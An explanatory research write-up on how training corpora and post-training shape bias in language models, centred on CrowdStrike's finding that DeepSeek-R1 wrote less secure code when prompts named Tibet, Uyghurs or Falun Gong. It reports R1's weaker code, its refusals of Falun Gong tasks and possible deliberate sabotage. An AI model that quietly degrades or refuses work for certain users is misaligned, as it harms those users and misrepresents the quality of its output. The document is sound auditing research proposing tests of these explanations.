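A model's design also affects how strongly it responds to its data. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) added controlled amounts of bias to training data and found that different architectures responded differently. The models also amplified some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, more than others. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same data with different objectives. Models trained to fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than models trained to predict the next word. Word counts can't explain this difference because they were identical for both kinds of model.

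### Where corpus counts fail

The clearest counterexample comes from *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), which counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near terms for six racial or ethnic groups in The Pile. It then used Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, to score sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For each disease, it ranked the groups by the corpus counts and by the models' scores.

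| Position in the ranking | Counts in The Pile | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Top | White for 87 of 89 diseases | Mostly Black or white |
| Second from bottom | Indigenous for 86 of 89 diseases | Hispanic for almost all diseases |
| Bottom | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander |

The models' rankings matched the corpus counts on the lowest group, but the match on the top group was generally poor. For gender, larger models followed the counts less closely than smaller ones. The match was no better for diseases that The Pile mentions often, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the differences. Even so, the models' rankings usually correlated more strongly with the corpus counts than with the real prevalence of the diseases in the United States, where the correlation was close to zero.

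The counts may explain part of the mismatch. Chen and colleagues found it too slow to check whether "white" referred to people, so a phrase like "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white patients. They also ranked groups by raw counts, so "white" could rank first for nearly every disease just because the word is common. PMI would correct for how common a word is, but not for mentions that don't refer to people.

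Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, found that OLMo-7B's completions about different cultures partly matched Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. They gave the model the opening of a sentence about what a neighbour from one of 110 cultures was eating or wearing, and collected 300 completions per culture for each topic. They searched Dolma for documents linking each food or garment to the culture.

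A document counted if it named the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined and the item appeared close enough to the culture's name for the model to read both at once. A document that named other cultures up to about twice as often also counted, but only if the item was within two sentences of the culture's name. The researchers then calculated what share of the documents containing the item met this test. If the share was unusually high for one culture, they classified the item as memorised for that culture.

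By this measure, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes were memorised. Many of the others were very common words, such as "chicken" and "jeans", which the model produced for more than half of all cultures. It also gave one culture's items to another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour. Cultures that appear frequently in Dolma had more memorised items, and some that appear rarely had none. A model's output about a rarely mentioned group may therefore reflect the words around other groups' names more than the words around that group's name.

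*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared how models trained on healthcare text and models trained on general web text prescribed opioids to different groups of patients. The models trained on healthcare text overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, among others, and underprescribed for elderly patients. The models trained on general web text showed a different pattern, and the paper describes such differences as often unpredictable.

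### From associated words to answer quality

These studies measure which words, groups or treatments a model favours. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether low-quality documents about a group lead to low-quality answers when a prompt mentions that group. The closest evidence concerns medical claims. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that some pretraining documents support disputed claims, which models can then repeat. But repeating a false claim is different from giving a worse answer because the prompt contains a particular name.

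A pretrained model can infer from the prompt what kind of document it is continuing, so a group's name that is more common in low-quality documents than in high-quality ones can make a low-quality continuation more likely.

Suppose 30% of the documents that mention a group are poor, compared with 20% of other documents. The odds of a poor document are the share that are poor divided by the share that aren't:

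- With the name: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- Without the name: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

The name therefore multiplies the odds by 0.429 / 0.25, or 1.71. If an assistant gives poor answers to 2% of otherwise similar prompts, its odds of a poor answer are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.035, or a probability of 0.035 / 1.035, about 3.4%.

| Poor answers without the name | Poor answers with the name |
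|---|---|
| 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.34% |

The calculation assumes that the model has learned how often the name appears in low-quality documents. That is plausible for a common name, since models learn many word associations early in training. But a model may have seen too few documents about a rarely mentioned group to learn this. If it has learned the pattern only partly, the multiplier will be closer to 1.

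"Poor" also has to mean the same thing for documents and answers. A group whose name appears in badly spelt comments might get more misspelt answers, but this doesn't imply that the group would get less secure code. To predict code security, the 30% and 20% would have to be the percentages of code files that contain vulnerabilities.

The most doubtful assumption is that the name is as informative alongside the rest of the prompt as it is alone. Suppose documents about the group are worse mainly because many of them are forum posts. A prompt that reads like a professional specification already makes a forum post unlikely, so the name adds little. If 21% of the documents that resemble the prompt and mention the group are poor, compared with 20% of those that resemble it but don't mention the group, the multiplier is only 1.06, and the assistant's rate rises from 2% to 2.1%.

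The raw difference is therefore more relevant to a short prompt that contains little besides the name, while the adjusted difference is more relevant to a detailed one. Neither accounts for the separate effect of term frequency.

### What post-training might change

Post-training teaches a model to give good answers instead of simply continuing the prompt in the same style. In the calculation, this could affect the assistant in several ways. Suppose the pretrained model gives poor answers 20% of the time without the name and 30% with it, and post-training cuts the first rate to 2%:

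| Effect of post-training | Poor answers with the name | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to ignore the name as a sign of quality | 2% | 1 |
| The odds of a poor answer fall equally for all prompts | 3.4% | 1.71 |
| Prompts with the name improve less than others | 5% | 2.58 |

In the second case, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.4, but the relative increase grows from 50% to 69%. The third case could occur if the post-training examples rarely mention the group.

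The evidence on stereotypes suggests that post-training leaves many associations in place. OLMo 2 1B assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 59.7% of CrowS-Pairs both before and after post-training, although some types of bias changed by a few points. Yahia and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of three small models from different families, measuring how much more probability each version assigned to stereotyped sentences about gender, race and professions. Across the nine comparisons, post-training changed this difference by −8.9% to +14.1%.

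They then added random noise to the model's representation of a word such as "Italy", which weakened the preference, and restored the original values to see how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained version, values copied from the pretrained version worked almost as well as the original ones, and vice versa. At the point in the network they compared, the difference was at most 0.024 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. The two versions therefore seem to represent these associations in much the same way.

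Chen and colleagues found something similar in much larger models, versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Two common post-training methods barely changed how the model ranked racial and ethnic groups for each disease. The ranking changed more in the official chat version, which was trained with human feedback, and in a version trained further on medical text.

These results measure the probabilities that models assign to sentences researchers wrote, not the quality of the models' own answers. Post-training might leave a stereotype intact but still teach the model to write secure code whatever the prompt mentions. Yahia and colleagues also tried a benchmark that requires answers, but the results were hard to interpret because the smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question.

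A researcher could test the calculation by adding a group's name to prompts and scoring the answers with the same measure used for the documents. Starting with a pretrained model makes sense because the expected gap is larger. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 independent answers with the name and 290 without it, at 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3.4% in an assistant takes about 2,150 of each.

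The Pythia experiment suggests a way to test whether the quality of the documents around a group's name affects a model's answers. Researchers could swap the names of two groups throughout the last fifth of the training data and retrain the model on that part. If document quality matters, the gap between the two groups should shrink or reverse. The names should be about equally common, so that the swap changes which documents each name appears in but not how often it appears.

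## Could the training data explain one model's worse code for some groups?

Poor training data could explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for some groups, but nobody appears to have tested this. Several results fit a political explanation better. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the best-known figure may be too high.

### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code. The researchers added details irrelevant to the tasks: a type of organisation ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"), or both. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variants, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 per variant.

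A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). This model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person also scored. R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time without trigger words and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but gives no rates.

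The judge could have created some of the gap. Code for a Uyghur organisation may contain the word "Uyghur", for instance in a page title, and the judge may score the code lower because of it. Replacing the names before scoring would prevent this, but the published method mentions no such step. A check of 85 answers is also too small to show whether the judge is equally accurate for each group.

### Is 27.2% a selected extreme?

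Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a column on the website Lawfare, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad result. The 27.2% figure comes from one specific scenario, and the report gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other requests involving Tibet. It also gives rates for two Western models only on prompts without trigger words, so readers can't tell whether trigger words make those models' code worse too.

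Earlier press coverage supports this criticism. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post article from September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike published its report. According to the article, 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the prompt asked for an industrial control system and named no group. If both figures come from the same test, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points, not 8.2. With 250 answers for each prompt, the margin of error is about 7.6 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

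Picking out a high rate from many variants makes chance a bigger concern. If none of the phrases had any effect and the true rate were always 19%, the highest of 120 variants would typically reach about 25%, only a little below the 27.2%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the highest rate in the Post's article, 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State.

### Later tests

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz reports trying to repeat the study with two triggers and a control, using 20 tasks with five runs each, and finding no noticeable difference. But the judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. Even if the triggers had multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by as much as CrowdStrike's figures imply, a test of this size,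 with 100 answers per condition, would have detected the effect only about one time in five. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

Tests of newer models have found similar effects for other customers. *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, used CrowdStrike's prompt pattern on four Chinese models and one American one. When the prompt named a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder but only 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs produced code that Booz Allen could score, mainly because of refusals. If models refuse some tasks more often for one customer, the remaining answers can't be compared fairly across customers.

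*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by the company Hirundo. Qwen3-Coder built the same app for storing secrets 190 times for each of several customers, and the testers attacked the running apps. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports that 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor failed, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets.

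Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This suggests the insecure code is connected to the model's political associations. However, it doesn't show when the model learned them, because pretraining and post-training change the same weights. Hirundo also sells this kind of alteration and tested the gaps on only one type of app.

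### Three explanations

Poor training data could explain the worse code. According to the Washington Post, coding projects from Tibet or Xinjiang may be of lower quality or come from less experienced developers. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* adds that there may be fewer good examples from such regions. This explanation is plausible because Improta and colleagues showed that removing flawed code from fine-tuning data improves a model's code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) suggests that even when models add security measures, they may copy weaknesses from training examples of those measures.

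But if a Tibetan developer's code never mentions Tibet, a model can't learn to associate the name with that code. The Post also reported that R1's code for Taiwan was somewhat worse, but gave no rate. The explanation fits poorly with that result, because Taiwan has a large software industry.

CrowdStrike tentatively favours the explanation that R1's worse code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to give politically acceptable answers. R1 could then have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, which could have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful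 answers to other questions. In R1's case, the insecure code would be the unintended effect.

R1's refusals offer some support for the idea that its training explains the worse code. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. But they don't show that the training behind them also made R1's code less secure.

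A negative association could also come from pretraining. If most documents about Falun Gong in the training data are hostile, R1 could learn the association without any special political training. A study of document quality would not detect this, because hostile articles can be well written. The high rate for the Islamic State is also consistent with this explanation, since both Chinese and Western sources condemn the group.

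DeepSeek could have deliberately trained R1 to write weaker code for certain groups, perhaps under government direction. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* points out that flawed code is a less obvious form of sabotage than a refusal and could make later hacking easier. But CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. One of CrowdStrike's examples, code for a Tibetan financial institution, wasn't even valid PHP, which a programmer would soon notice.

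### What the training data would have to show

In CrowdStrike's test, the odds of vulnerable code were:

- Without trigger words: 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.235
- Control system in Tibet: 0.272 / 0.728 = 0.374

The odds ratio is 0.374 / 0.235, or about 1.6. If the model has fully learned how often the name appears with vulnerable code, and post-training preserves that ratio, the odds that a training file is vulnerable must also be about 1.6 times as high when the file mentions Tibet. If the fair comparison is with other control systems (22.8%), the required ratio is only about 1.27.

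| Vulnerable files without the name | Needed with the name (ratio 1.6) | Needed with the name (ratio 1.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 28.5% | 24.0% |

These targets are uncertain. With 250 independent answers per prompt, the 95% range is about 1.05 to 2.4 for the first ratio and 0.8 to 1.9 for the second. If the model has learned the pattern only partly, the difference in the data would have to be larger.

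The comparison should use files similar to the code that the prompts asked for. A list of time zones that mentions Tibet is little evidence of how people write payment software for a Tibetan bank. Finding enough suitable files may be hard. Distinguishing a vulnerability rate of 1% from one of 1.6% takes about 5,900 independent files per group, even with perfect vulnerability labels, and real scanners miss many flaws.

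### What open corpora can say about DeepSeek's data

DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data. That data probably includes many of the same English web pages and public GitHub files as the open corpora. If files that mention Tibet are worse in several open corpora, they are probably worse in DeepSeek's data too, unless DeepSeek filtered them out.

Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because DeepSeek probably used much more Chinese text than most open corpora contain and may have used private code or text written by other models. Open corpora also contain no information about R1's post-training.

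A researcher can still calculate what share of the unseen files would have to be vulnerable. Suppose 5% of comparison files are vulnerable, and 7.7% of files that mention Tibet would have to be to explain the model's worse code. Suppose also that open corpora contain 80% of the Tibet files DeepSeek used, and that only 5% of those are vulnerable. The remaining 20% would then need a rate of about 19%, nearly four times the rate in comparison files. If the open corpora contain only half of the Tibet files, the rest would need a rate of about 10.5%, which is more plausible.

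### Tests that separate the explanations

| Explanation | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Poor training data | No gap in the pretrained model; an open model whose data has the required gap but whose code doesn't |
| Side effect of political training | An equally large gap before that training, or in a model that never had it |
| Deliberate instruction | The same gap in models from unrelated developers, or before any training that could have taught it |

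A researcher can run CrowdStrike's prompts on a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, and search its training data for the names in those prompts. If mentioning Tibet worsens Olmo 3's code as much as R1's, Chinese political training isn't needed to explain the effect. If Olmo 3 writes equally good code for every group, and the training documents that mention each group are equally good, we can conclude little about R1, whose training data may differ.

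The researcher could also test the side-effect explanation directly on an open model by fine-tuning one copy on official Chinese answers to political questions that contain no code, and another on neutral answers. If the first copy doesn't write worse code for the groups concerned, political training is a less likely cause.

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model whose weights are also public, so both can be tested for a gap in code quality between groups. The base model may not follow instructions reliably, so the test should give it the start of a code file with a comment naming the customer. A gap only in R1 would be evidence against poor pretraining data as the cause. A gap in both would be evidence against post-training as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the gap came from poor code, hostile text or political material that DeepSeek may have added during pretraining.

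Results can also depend on which copy of R1 researchers test. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that R1 on DeepSeek's website differed from other models on questions sensitive to China, while a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Tests of the website could therefore measure controls that aren't in the downloadable model.

CrowdStrike also found the bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Testing the original Llama would show whether the bias came from R1. If it did, Llama's pretraining data didn't cause the bias in the smaller model, but R1's pretraining data could still be the source.

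**Prompt language.** Researchers can run the same tasks in English and Chinese. If poor data is the cause, the gap should be larger in the language with worse files about the group. A side effect of political training would probably appear in both. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 scored zero in both languages on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat scored five in Chinese. Comparing prompt languages gives weaker evidence than the other tests because programmers around the world write much of their code in English.

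**Equally rare but uncontroversial groups.** An irrelevant detail alone may change a model's code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) described the user in 18 ways, varying nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs from two models. The programs' security showed no systematic pattern. But with these descriptions, the share of problems Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate with every description.

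A test of R1 should therefore include groups that appear about as often as Uyghurs in code and text but aren't politically sensitive in China. If R1's code is just as bad for them, both political explanations become less likely, and the cause may be rarity or distraction. For some of these groups, the training code that mentions them should also be as poor as the training code that mentions Uyghurs. If R1 writes normal code for those groups, poor training data becomes a less likely explanation.

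Each test needs about 1,500 independent answers per condition to detect a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%, six times as many as CrowdStrike collected per prompt.
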